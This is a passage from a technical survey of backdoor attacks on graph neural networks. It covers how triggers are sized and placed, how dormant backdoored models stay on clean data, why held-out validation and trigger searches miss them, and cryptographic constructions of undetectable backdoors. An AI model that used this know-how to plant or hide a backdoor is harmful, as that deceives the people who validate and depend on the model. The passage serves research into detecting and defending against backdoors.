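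An attacker can compensate for dilution by adding more trigger nodes. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang and colleagues argue that any effective trigger must send the victim enough signal to outweigh the clean evidence. They tested triggers of different sizes on Cora, a citation network in which the average paper has about four links. The attack success rate rose from 74.8% with one trigger node to 92.4% with three and 97.3% with five. These results are consistent with dilution but don't isolate its effect, because the researchers didn't vary the victims' degrees and a larger trigger may also be easier for the model to learn.

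The attacker can also make a single trigger node stronger. For example, a trigger account with $b=3$ would give the victim with 20 neighbours a score of about 0.14. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) joined one new node to each victim in BlogCatalog, a social network with an average degree of about 66. When the new node had 400 active features, their most effective method moved between 94% and 99% of nodes into the target class, depending on the class. With 200 features, the range was 83% to 95%. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor, but they leave the model's weights unchanged, so it is closer to an adversarial example, although dilution works the same way in both cases.

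The amount of dilution also depends on how the GNN combines neighbours. If the detector took the maximum of each feature instead of the mean, one trigger account would raise the score to 8 no matter how many neighbours the victim had.

Extra trigger nodes help the attack only if a path connects them to the victim. Yang and colleagues found that two of the attacks they tested tended to produce disconnected triggers on PubMed, so only one trigger node interacted with the victim. For the same reason, deleting the edge between trigger and victim defeats the attack, as *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out. In the example with four neighbours, deleting that edge returns the score from 0.5 to $-1$. Deleting an edge to an ordinary neighbour would raise it to 0.8, because fewer clean nodes would remain in the average.

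### How far the trigger reaches

The graph convolutional network usually weights neighbours by degree instead of taking a plain average. If $d_v$ is one plus the number of neighbours of node $v$, the layer that Chen and colleagues use is, for a single node,

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(k)} \sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right)$$

This is called degree normalisation. It gives more weight to neighbours with few links, which can help an attacker. A trigger account linked only to the victim has $d_u=2$, so it counts twice as much as a neighbour with seven links, for which $d_u=8$.

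Degree normalisation also changes how far a trigger's effects travel. Suppose accounts are linked in a long chain, and each has $a=-1$ and $b=0$. The detector has two layers, again without ReLU, and applies the same scoring rule to the final averages. A fraudster links a trigger account to one account in the middle of the chain.

| Account | Score without trigger | With trigger, plain average | With trigger, degree normalisation |
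|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −1 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| One edge from victim | −1 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
| Two edges from victim | −1 | −1 | −0.985 |
| Three edges from victim | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the plain average, the first layer brings the trigger's features to the victim, and the second carries them to the victim's neighbours. Accounts two edges from the victim would need a third layer to receive them. Without it, every input to their scores is unchanged, so the scores are exactly the same as before. In general, $K$ layers carry the trigger's features $K$ edges from the trigger node, which is $K-1$ edges beyond the victim.

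With degree normalisation, the accounts two edges from the victim also change slightly. Linking the trigger raises the victim's $d_v$ from 3 to 4, so the victim's neighbours give it less weight in the first layer, and the second layer passes that change on. A small effect therefore reaches $K$ edges beyond the victim. This effect contains none of the trigger's features, so the weight of 8 does not affect it, and any new link to the victim could cause a similar shift.

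A formula that Chen and colleagues use to approximate the network covers both dilution and distance. Without ReLU, a network with $K$ layers computes

$$S^K X W$$

where $X$ contains all the nodes' features, $W$ is the product of the layers' weight matrices and $S$ contains the factors $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ for linked nodes and for each node with itself. The entry of $S^K$ for nodes $v$ and $u$ is the total weight with which $u$'s features reach $v$. It tends to be small if the nodes along the way have many neighbours, and it is zero if $u$ and $v$ are more than $K$ edges apart. Putting ReLU back doesn't extend the reach, because it acts on each node separately.

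Much of a dense graph can still lie within $K$ edges of the victim. In BlogCatalog, a typical victim has about 66 neighbours. If those neighbours' own neighbours didn't overlap, 4,356 of the graph's 5,196 nodes would lie within two edges of the victim. In a two-layer GNN, the trigger's features could reach only the 66 neighbours, but the effect of the victim's changed degree could reach all 4,356 nodes.

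### Dormant models and undisturbed bystanders

A bystander is a node that has no trigger attached but belongs to a graph where another node does. It is easy to confuse the claim that a backdoored model is dormant with the claim that bystanders are undisturbed. Let $f_\theta(v;G)$ be the backdoored model's output for node $v$ in the clean graph $G$, and let $f_{\theta_\circ}$ be the honest model. The two claims are

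$$\text{dormancy:}\quad f_\theta(v;G) = f_{\theta_\circ}(v;G)$$

$$\text{undisturbed bystanders:}\quad f_\theta(v;G\oplus g) = f_\theta(v;G)$$

Dormancy means that a backdoored model behaves like a clean model on the same trigger-free graph, which depends on what the backdoored model learned. The claim about bystanders instead compares one model's outputs on a graph with and without the trigger. For nodes beyond the trigger's reach, the architecture guarantees that these outputs are the same whatever the model's weights, even if the model misclassifies every clean node.

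Conversely, a trigger can disturb clean nodes near the victim even when the model is perfectly dormant. In the chain, the victim's neighbours moved from $-1$ to $-0.25$ under the plain average. They kept their label, but a shift of that size would change the label of a neighbour that had scored $-0.5$. When researchers measure clean accuracy in a graph that also contains triggers, some of the supposedly clean nodes may be within a trigger's reach. The measured accuracy then reflects both the model's dormancy and the triggers' effect on those nodes.

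Xi and colleagues combine the two claims in the version of GTA for a single large graph. Their attacker replaces a subgraph $s$ with the trigger $g$. Let $G'$ be the resulting graph, $\mathcal{N}_K(s)$ the nodes within $K$ edges of $s$, and $\mathcal{V}_U$ the unlabelled nodes. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{atk}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\in\mathcal{N}_K(s)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(v;G'),\, y_t\big)$$

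$$\ell_{\mathrm{ret}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\in\mathcal{V}_U\setminus\mathcal{N}_K(s)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(v;G'),\, f_{\theta_\circ}(v;G)\big)$$

The attack loss pushes every node near the trigger towards the target class. For distant nodes, the retention loss penalizes any difference between the backdoored model's output in the altered graph and the original model's output in the clean graph. The trigger can't reach those nodes, so adding it doesn't change the backdoored model's output for them. The attacker therefore only has to train the backdoor to stay dormant on the clean graph.

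In their experiments, clean accuracy on nodes more than $K$ edges from the trigger fell by 0.9 percentage points in a network of Bitcoin transactions and by 2.4 in a network of Facebook pages. The altered weights must have caused these losses, because the trigger had no effect on those nodes. The figures exclude innocent nodes near the trigger, which the attack treats as targets. In the payment example, such nodes would include honest customers who trade with the fraudster.

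*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in GNNs that keep learning new tasks, where the attacker attaches triggers to chosen nodes called anchors. Its Proposition 2 includes the bystander claim that nodes outside the anchor's $K$-hop computation graph, meaning more than $K$ edges from the anchor, keep the same representations. The one-sentence proof is that these nodes receive the same messages as before. Because the paper measures distance from the anchor and not from the trigger, its limit also covers the effect of the anchor's changed degree.

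The proposition also limits how much the trigger can change the anchor's own representation. For a trigger with $m$ nodes and edge density $\rho$, the change is at most

$$C_x B_X + C_A\sqrt{m\rho}$$

where $B_X$ limits the size of the trigger's features, and the constants $C_x$ and $C_A$ describe how sensitive the GNN is to added features and edges. This half is less informative. Li and colleagues assume that such constants exist and don't calculate them, and the anchor's degree doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't show how dilution varies between victims.

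### Where locality fails

The distance limit applies to node representations, so it doesn't protect a prediction about a whole graph. The readout includes the nodes that the trigger has changed, so the trigger can affect the graph's label from anywhere in the graph. Other graphs are separate inputs, so the trigger doesn't affect them.

Dilution can still occur, but it now depends on the size of the graph. If a readout averaged 100 ordinary nodes with $a=-1$ and applied the scoring rule above, an attacker would need to add 13 trigger nodes. This may be one reason to scale triggers with the graphs. Zhang and colleagues do so by setting the trigger's size as a percentage of the average number of nodes, but they don't test this explanation directly.

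Global attention removes the distance limit because each node can receive information from every other node within a single layer, whether or not a path joins them. Each node's attention weights must add up to one, so adding even an ordinary node slightly changes the weights throughout the graph. A backdoored model could also learn to give the trigger a large weight.

Models that turn images into graphs of objects and their relations provide indirect evidence. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measured the share of attention such models gave to the part of the image containing the trigger. In OvSGTR, the share rose from 0.17% without a backdoor to 7.7% with one, averaged over 1,000 images. In RelationFormer, it rose from 0.44% to 15.3% in the second-to-last layer but fell slightly in the last, from 0.63% to 0.57%. These models attend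 to regions of an image rather than nodes of a given graph, so the results are only an analogy for GNNs with global attention.

Retraining on a graph that contains triggers can also spread their effect beyond the distance limit, even in an ordinary message-passing GNN. The limit applies only while the weights are fixed. Training changes the weights, which all nodes share, so a trigger in one part of the graph can alter predictions anywhere. Nodes near a mislabelled node are particularly exposed, because their representations overlap with its representation. Dai and colleagues warn that giving a false label to a node with many neighbours could reduce accuracy enough to reveal the attack, so their method penalises high-degree nodes when choosing which nodes to poison.

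In tests on Cora, Yang and colleagues increased the number of poisoned training nodes from 10 to 160 while keeping the trigger at three nodes. Accuracy on clean test nodes fell from 82.0% to 78.1%. The test nodes came from a separate graph, so the poisoned training nodes couldn't send them messages. The extra poisoning most likely reduced accuracy by changing the model's shared weights.

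## How dormant backdoored models are in experiments

In most published tests, a backdoored GNN is only slightly less accurate on clean inputs than a model without the backdoor. The drop in accuracy ranges from nothing measurable to almost eight percentage points. Even when the overall drop is small, one kind of error can increase by more.

### Clean accuracy and attack success

Yang and colleagues ran four attacks on four graphs before applying their defence. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks, and Flickr is a network of images. They trained on 80% of each graph and tested on the rest. They poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in PubMed, 160 in Flickr and 565 in OGB-arxiv, which is less than half a percent of the nodes in each training graph. They attached a three-node trigger to each poisoned node.

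The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. SBA uses random subgraphs, following Zhang and colleagues. GTA, by Xi and colleagues, computes a trigger for each victim. UGBA, by Dai, Lin and colleagues, makes the trigger nodes resemble the victim, while DPGBA, from 2024, makes them resemble real nodes in the graph. Each cell below gives clean accuracy without the backdoor, then with it, and the ASR in brackets, all in percent.

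| Attack | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 83.2 → 83.1 (49.8) | 85.1 → 85.1 (28.6) | 65.2 → 66.1 (47.3) | 45.3 → 45.2 (90.0) |
| GTA | 83.6 → 75.9 (97.9) | 85.2 → 82.1 (94.5) | 65.1 → 62.7 (93.7) | 42.9 → 42.6 (100.0) |
| UGBA | 83.6 → 79.2 (94.1) | 85.2 → 82.3 (91.8) | 65.1 → 66.0 (99.0) | 44.6 → 42.7 (100.0) |
| DPGBA | 83.7 → 80.7 (94.4) | 85.2 → 83.4 (95.2) | 64.9 → 65.5 (92.3) | 43.5 → 43.8 (91.7) |

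On average, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 67.9%, and the attack success rate was 85.0%. The backdoor was least dormant with GTA on Cora, where accuracy fell by 7.7 points, or about 21 extra errors on some 270 clean test nodes. The type of GNN made little difference to this result, as accuracy under GTA was between 75.2% and 75.9% for all three types that Yang and colleagues tried.

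On OGB-arxiv, three of the four backdoors appear to improve accuracy. This is probably random variation between runs, since the accuracy of models without a backdoor also varied, from 42.9% to 45.3% on Flickr.

SBA looks almost perfectly dormant, but on three of the graphs its attack succeeded less than half the time. If a model has barely learned to respond to a trigger, the backdoor is unlikely to make it misclassify clean nodes, so a low accuracy loss is impressive only when the ASR is also high. By that standard, the strongest results in the table are UGBA and DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, and GTA on Flickr.

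*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports similar tests of three of these attacks, again with triggers of at most three nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a model trained on clean data was 65.8% accurate. With DPGBA's backdoor, accuracy was 65.72% and the ASR was 95.63%. GTA also left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.76%, but its ASR was only 75.34%. UGBA had an ASR of 98.82% but lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

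The two sets of results for GTA on Cora differ. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports a clean accuracy of 82.6% and an ASR of 99.0%, even though its attacker poisoned 40 nodes instead of 10. Yang and colleagues found almost the same ASR but an accuracy seven points lower. They tuned the attacks for strong attack performance, which may have reduced accuracy. Whatever the reason, how dormant a backdoor is depends on how researchers implement the attack as well as on its design. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* also reports lower accuracy for GTA than for UGBA and DPGBA on a network of physics researchers (89.3% versus about 96%).

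In 2020, Xi and colleagues reported even smaller losses of clean accuracy in graph classification. Their GTA backdoor had an ASR of 100% in a malware detector, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. On molecules from an AIDS drug-screening dataset, its ASR was 98.0% and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. ASRs were lower in their two node classification tests. The ASR was 89.7% on Bitcoin transactions, with a 0.9-point drop in clean accuracy, and 69.1% on Facebook pages, with a 2.4-point drop.

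### Errors that overall accuracy hides

An attacker who wants fraud to pass as legitimate trains the model to label inputs "legitimate" when they contain a trigger. To check whether the model also favors this target class without the trigger, researchers can count how many clean inputs from other classes it assigns to the target class, then compare that count with the count for a model without the backdoor. We call the increase leakage.

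In one of the two founding papers, Zhang and colleagues published the figures needed to measure dormancy, though they presented them as a test of whether the attack needs triggers in both training and testing. The table gives the percentage of non-target graphs that each model assigned to the target class.

| Dataset | Honest model, no trigger | Honest model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
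|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40 | 51 | 45 | 78 |
| Twitter | 19 | 24 | 28 | 82 |
| COLLAB | 25 | 52 | 37 | 75 |

Leakage is the difference between the two "no trigger" columns. It was 5 percentage points for Bitcoin transactions, 9 for Twitter accounts and 12 for COLLAB, the dataset of scientific collaborations. On Twitter, the backdoored model accepted about 22 more of the 245 fake test accounts as genuine than the clean model did, even without a trigger. The backdoor was still mostly dormant, since adding the trigger raised the share of fake accounts accepted from 28% to 82%.

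Overall accuracy understates this change because it also counts inputs that belong to the target class. A model that leans towards the target label makes no extra mistakes on those inputs and may even correct some old ones. With two labels, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} = \pi\,\Delta_{\mathrm{gain}} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{leak}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of clean inputs that belong to the target class, $\Delta_{\mathrm{leak}}$ is the leakage and $\Delta_{\mathrm{gain}}$ is the rise in the model's accuracy on target-class inputs.

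About half of the Twitter test accounts were genuine, so leakage of 9 points would on its own lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a fall of only two points, from 71% to 69%. The formula implies that the backdoored model recognised about 5% more of the genuine accounts, which offset more than half of the loss. (Another of their tables puts the backdoored model's accuracy at 67%, which would leave almost no gain.) If only 2% of accounts were fake, the same leakage would be even harder to see, because it would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

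On Bitcoin, the model became worse at recognising illicit transactions but stayed about as good at recognising licit ones. Overall accuracy fell by three points, and leakage accounts for about 2.5 of them. The Twitter figures follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra errors to a general loss of accuracy, which with two labels automatically sends more fraud to the target class. But a general loss would have affected both classes, so their own figures suggest something more specific.

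### False labels and accidental activation

The false labels in the training data are one likely source of leakage. Zhang and colleagues chose 5% of the training graphs at random and gave them all the target label. About half already had it, so in the Twitter training set this relabeled roughly 25 of the 489 fake accounts as "genuine". Apart from the trigger, these accounts still looked fake, so the model may have learned to classify similar accounts as genuine.

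An attack with truthful labels provides some evidence that false labels lower clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 160 Cora nodes using DPGBA with false labels, clean accuracy was 78.1%. In a variant with truthful labels, it was 82.5%, close to the 83.7% of a model without a backdoor, and the attack success rate was still 81.2%. The variant also used one trigger node instead of three, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because the same change raised accuracy by just one percentage point in a test with 10 poisoned nodes and false labels.

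The other likely source is accidental activation, in which a clean graph happens to contain something that the model mistakes for the trigger. On Twitter, the trigger raised the share of fake accounts labelled genuine by 63 points, and the leakage was 9 points, so accidental activation would explain all the leakage if about one in seven clean fake accounts set off the backdoor. That could have happened, because the trigger was a patch of 13 nodes with a density of 0.8 and the Twitter graphs were already dense. Zhang and colleagues did not check which clean graphs the model got wrong, so their results cannot separate the two sources.

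Accidental activation should depend on how rare the trigger is. As described earlier, the attack by Zhang and colleagues worked better with purely random triggers than with natural-looking ones, and its success dipped when the trigger was exactly as dense as the surrounding graph. These experiments measured attack success rather than leakage, but a model that cannot distinguish the trigger from ordinary subgraphs must either respond to both, which causes leakage, or ignore both, which makes the attack fail. Clean graphs greatly outnumber poisoned ones in training, so the model will more often learn to ignore both.

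A trigger's shape alone does not determine how rare the trigger is. On Bitcoin, the default trigger had only three nodes and was probably a triangle or a chain. Almost every transaction graph must already contain a three-node chain, and many would contain a triangle. The model must therefore have responded to something other than the presence of the shape, perhaps to how rewiring three random nodes changed the rest of the graph.

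In node classification, a trigger's rarity in clean data does not predict the loss of accuracy very well. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DPGBA lowered accuracy by about one point on average and GTA by 3.4 points, even though DPGBA's triggers imitate real nodes and so should be easier to confuse with clean data than GTA's. These are overall accuracies, so they may not reveal some leakage.

### Trading dormancy for success

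Larger triggers are easier to learn but tend to disturb clean predictions more. Yang and colleagues increased DPGBA's trigger on Cora from one node to five, which raised the attack success rate by more than 20 points and lowered clean accuracy from 83.0% to 79.3%. In graph classification, Xi and colleagues found that larger triggers lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points.

*BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) describes the same trade-off for models with several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. Earlier attacks on graph classification overwrite part of the graph with the trigger. Khan and colleagues say this distorts the graph and makes multiple triggers interfere with one another, so they add the trigger as new nodes instead. They report little loss of clean accuracy. Khan and colleagues attach each trigger to every test graph, including graphs already in its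 target class, so their ASRs are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

In node classification, Xi and colleagues found that trigger size had little effect on clean accuracy, which they measured only on nodes beyond the trigger's reach. The number of features the attacker could change mattered more. When they raised the limit from 1% of a node's features to 50%, the attack success rate on Bitcoin rose by 15 points, but clean accuracy fell, especially on Facebook. They explain that the model uses the same weights for every node's features, so learning to respond to altered features can affect predictions throughout the graph.

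With GTA, the attacker can also make the backdoor more dormant, but less successful, by running more retention steps for each trigger step.

More data can ease this trade-off. When Xi and colleagues gave the attacker 5% of the data from the AIDS task instead of 1%, GTA reduced clean accuracy by less and its ASR rose to 100%. The extra data presumably helped by giving the attacker more examples of the clean behaviour to preserve and more graphs on which to optimise the trigger.

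These options require the attacker to train the model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the defender trains it on a poisoned graph, and the attacker can protect clean accuracy only by choosing suitable triggers and victims. Adding another goal can then reduce clean accuracy substantially. When the researchers optimised DPGBA's triggers to evade their own detector, the undefended model on Cora had an ASR of 98.1% but a clean accuracy of only 71.6%, about 12 points below a model without a backdoor.

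### Triggers that work on honest models

Some triggers sometimes work even on a model that has no backdoor. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* trained a GNN on data from which DPGBA's triggers had been removed, then attached the triggers to test nodes. On Cora, the model assigned 34.72% of the triggered nodes to the target class, compared with the 14.29% expected from choosing at random among seven classes. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, the figures were 5.4% and 2.5%. The paper attributes this to the triggers' similarity to the neighbours of nodes in the target class. A GNN classifies a node partly by its neighbours, so attaching such a trigger makes the target label more likely even in a clean model.

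Random choice, at 14.29%, is a rough baseline. A clean Cora model misclassifies about 17% of nodes. If it spread those errors evenly over the six wrong labels, it would assign only about 3% of untriggered nodes from other classes to the target class. If the test counted only nodes from other classes, the trigger affected the clean model much more than the comparison with 14.29% suggests.

The honest model has no backdoor, so its errors are adversarial examples in the sense defined earlier. The backdoor still accounts for most of DPGBA's success, since the ASR on backdoored models was 97.7% on Cora and 95.6% on OGB-arxiv. But a company that removed every poisoned example before training would still be vulnerable to the attacks that succeed through imitation.

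### Triggers that occur naturally

A semantic trigger is a feature that already occurs in ordinary data, such as a particular chemical element in a molecule. In *A Semantic Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, Dai, Xiong and Cao (2023) used a type of node as the trigger and planted the backdoor by relabeling training graphs that already contained it. With less than 5% of the training set poisoned, the models misclassified about 99.9% of unmodified test graphs that contained enough trigger nodes. When they inserted the trigger into other graphs at random places, the attack success rate was lower but still above 82%.

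Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, keep the training labels truthful. They define a semantic trigger as a type of node that occurs naturally in the training set. In their datasets, it could be an element in a molecule, or a word or emoticon in a tweet. To choose one, they calculate each node's degree centrality,

$$DC_i = \frac{d_i}{n-1}$$

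where $d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$ and $n$ is the number of nodes in its graph. They add up these values for each type of node across all training graphs outside the target class, then pick the type with the lowest total. A type can have a low total because it is rare or because its nodes have few links, so the method favours rare triggers without guaranteeing them.

With 3% of the training graphs poisoned and three trigger nodes per graph, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99.5% on all five datasets. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and it rose on three of the four molecular datasets, by up to 1.15 points. With only one trigger node, the ASR was still between 86% and 99%.

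Sun and Dai do not report how often the chosen node type appears in clean graphs, so the small accuracy losses are hard to interpret. The trigger may have been so rare that it almost never activated the backdoor by accident. But they also define "benign" samples as those without the trigger. If they used this definition when measuring accuracy, they excluded the clean graphs that would have activated the backdoor by accident.

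Whether such a backdoor is dormant therefore depends on what counts as a clean input. Suppose the trigger is bromine. If any molecule that nobody has tampered with counts as clean, the backdoor is not dormant, because ordinary molecules that contain bromine activate it, and chemists could trigger it without knowing it exists. If only bromine-free molecules count as clean, the same backdoor can appear perfectly dormant.

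## Why ordinary validation passes a backdoored model

A company usually tests a fraud detector on labelled accounts held out of training before deploying it. The share that the detector classifies correctly estimates its average accuracy on similar accounts. A backdoor barely affects this average because it acts on inputs that ordinary customers almost never produce.

### Rare triggers

Let $p$ be the probability that an ordinary input contains the trigger by chance. The accuracy that a held-out test estimates is

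$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\mathrm{clean}} + p\,A_{\mathrm{trig}}$$

where $A_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger and $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$ its accuracy on inputs with it. Suppose $p$ is one in a million and the backdoor cuts $A_{\mathrm{trig}}$ from 85% to 5%. Average accuracy then falls by 0.00008 percentage points.

The test set probably won't contain the trigger. If each input independently has probability $p$ of containing it, the chance that $N$ inputs include at least one trigger is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is one in a million, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 inputs, and the test set would need about three million labelled accounts to raise it to 95%. Even then, the backdoor would probably add only a few errors to the roughly 450,000 that an 85% accurate model would make anyway.

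After deployment, the trigger no longer appears only by rare chance, because the fraudster adds it deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but spot checks miss its behaviour on rare inputs. A dishonest contractor could then sell applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval.

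The calculation changes when the trigger occurs naturally. If 1% of molecules contain the trigger element, a test on 10,000 molecules includes about 100 of them. Suppose all 100 belong outside the target class, and the backdoored model misclassifies 95 where a clean model would misclassify 15. Overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. A chemist who sorted the errors by element would see the problem at once, but one who checked only the overall score would see just a slightly weaker model.

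### Sampling noise and the missing twin

Many backdoors also cost a little accuracy on clean inputs, as the experiments above show. This loss is usually hard to see because a test score depends partly on which inputs happen to be in the test. For a model with accuracy $a$, the typical size of this random error, called the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test inputs. At 85% accuracy and 1,000 inputs, it is about 1.1 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy had dropped to 84.5% would still score above 85% about a third of the time. The company would need about 20,000 labelled inputs before a half-point loss was twice the standard error.

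Academic benchmarks can be much smaller. Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on about 271 Cora nodes, so the standard error is about 2.2 points. In a single run, even the three-point loss they report for DPGBA could easily be due to chance.

A larger test set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company also has to know what the accuracy should have been. Ideally, it would compare the model with an otherwise identical model that hasn't been tampered with, using the same inputs for both, which cancels much of the noise. Suppose that on 3% of inputs, one model is right and the other is wrong. With 1,000 shared inputs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 points if each model had its own test set. But a company that downloads a model or outsources its training usually has no untampered version to compare it with, and if the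 company trains one on its own data and that data is poisoned, the second model will be backdoored too.

Comparing a suspect model with a separately trained clean one may not help much. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, studied a simple type of network with many random weights. They decided against comparing models input by input because even two clean models with different random weights made unrelated decisions on individual inputs. Two GNNs trained from different starting weights would probably agree more often, but a defender would still need to know how much clean models normally disagree. The best reference would be the model as it was before the tampering, but an attacker has no reason to provide it.

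### A contaminated validation set

The calculations so far assume that the attacker hasn't touched the test data. But a company may collect one labelled dataset and split it at random into a training set and a validation set. If the attacker has poisoned 5% of the whole dataset, about 5% of the validation set also carries the trigger and the false target label.

The table compares two models on such a validation set. The last row shows the scores they would get with the false labels corrected, assuming that there are two classes and that no triggered input truly belongs to the target class.

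| | Backdoored model | Honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the clean 95% | 84% | 85% |
| Share of the triggered 5% assigned to the target class | 95% | 10% |
| Validation score | 84.55% | 81.25% |
| Score with correct labels | 80.05% | 85.25% |

The backdoored model's validation score is $0.95 \times 84 + 0.05 \times 95 = 84.55$. It scores 3.3 points higher than the model without the backdoor, although it is less accurate on clean inputs and almost always wrong on triggered ones. Its score is higher because the false labels mark the prediction the trigger is meant to cause as correct.

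Even a small amount of contamination can reverse the ranking. On triggered inputs, the backdoored model gains 85 points over the honest one, while on clean inputs it loses only one. If $q$ is the contaminated share, the backdoored model scores higher when

$$85q > 1-q$$

which is true once $q$ exceeds about 1.2%.

Companies use validation scores to choose training settings, decide when to stop training and pick which model to deploy. If the validation set is contaminated, each of these decisions would favour models that had learned the trigger. A defence that removed the backdoor would seem to lower the model's accuracy by about three points. The bias is much weaker in clean-label attacks, because a model without the backdoor also gets most of the triggered examples right.

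Correcting the labels would fix the ranking, but this is harder for graphs than for images. As Yang and colleagues note, people can often spot a mislabelled image, whereas a node's features and connections rarely make its true label obvious. A payment company might have to wait for a fraud investigation to learn a label. It could instead collect validation data from a source that the attacker can't influence. This would remove the bias, but the data would still almost never contain the trigger.

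### Searching for the trigger

A defender can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up in the test data. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that would move images from all other classes into that class. It flags any class for which this change is unusually small.

Images suit a search for the trigger because each pixel has a fixed position and its brightness can change gradually, so the defender can start with a weak pattern and improve it in small steps. In a graph, an edge either exists or doesn't, and nodes have no fixed order. The number of possible triggers also grows quickly with their size. The 13-node trigger that Zhang and colleagues used on Twitter graphs has 78 pairs of nodes, which can be connected in $2^{78}$ ways, or about $3\times10^{23}$. Ignoring which node is which still leaves about 50 trillion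 different shapes. Even a five-node trigger could occupy any of about 75 million sets of nodes in a 100-node graph. The defender also doesn't know the trigger's size or target class.

The search may be easier than these counts suggest. The defender only needs to find any pattern that activates the backdoor, and in the Twitter experiment, other random subgraphs of the same size and density worked about as well as the trigger. The trigger's position was also random, so a defender could test each candidate in a few random places instead of all 75 million.

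*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes feature-based triggers that leave the graph's connections intact, so a search over connections alone would miss them. A defender who looks only for unusually dense patches could also miss a sparse trigger.

Triggers that vary with the input are even harder to detect. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs by measuring how much a trigger changes the features and connections of the nodes it replaces. They tested it on four models that classify molecules by toxicity, using 100 graphs from each of the two classes. One model had no backdoor, one contained their own GTA backdoor, and two contained simpler backdoors that used the same trigger for every graph.

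In the clean model, Neural Cleanse needed a larger change to move graphs into the target class than out of it. The same was true of the GTA model, so the method gave no reason to suspect a backdoor. The two simpler backdoors stood out because their target class was no longer harder to reach. Xi and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse misses GTA because it looks for one trigger that works on every input, whereas GTA can give each graph its own. They also let the search tailor a trigger to each graph, but this didn't expose GTA either. A tailored search finds smaller changes even in a clean model, so a small change is weaker evidence of a backdoor. The experiment covered only one task.

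Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a different search in *No Matter What You Do*. They trained a small network to generate triggers that make a backdoored GNN produce similar internal vectors for different graphs, and placed these triggers on the nodes that mattered least to the GNN's normal prediction. On the AIDS molecules, the recovered triggers succeeded 98% of the time against a backdoor with a random-subgraph trigger, and 100% of the time against GTA. A defender can therefore sometimes find a working substitute trigger even when the original triggers vary with the input.

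This was a relatively easy case because the original triggers had only about three nodes. The recovered triggers were also only approximate. The vectors they produced had a cosine similarity of about 0.62 with those from the original triggers, where 1 means the same direction.

Finding a trigger that works doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues placed the generated triggers at random instead of on unimportant nodes, the success rates were still 96% and 100%, but training the GNN to ignore these triggers removed the real backdoor less completely. The researchers suspect that the random version sometimes found only an adversarial example, which models without backdoors also have.

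### Backdoors that provably resist detection

For some models, researchers have proved that no efficient test can find the backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets its holder change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different label. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage.

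They prove this for two kinds of tester. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, as in ordinary validation. A white-box tester can also read every weight in the model.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's label only if the signature is valid.

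The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so no practical accuracy test could tell them apart. If a random string passes as a valid signature with probability $2^{-128}$, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a billion years would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering the backdoor.

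This backdoor lets its owner fully control the model's output for any input. Other people can't learn to trigger it by studying triggered inputs, because each new input needs a new signature. But someone who reads the model's weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

Their main white-box construction is for random Fourier features, the type of network that Collins and colleagues tested. It classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

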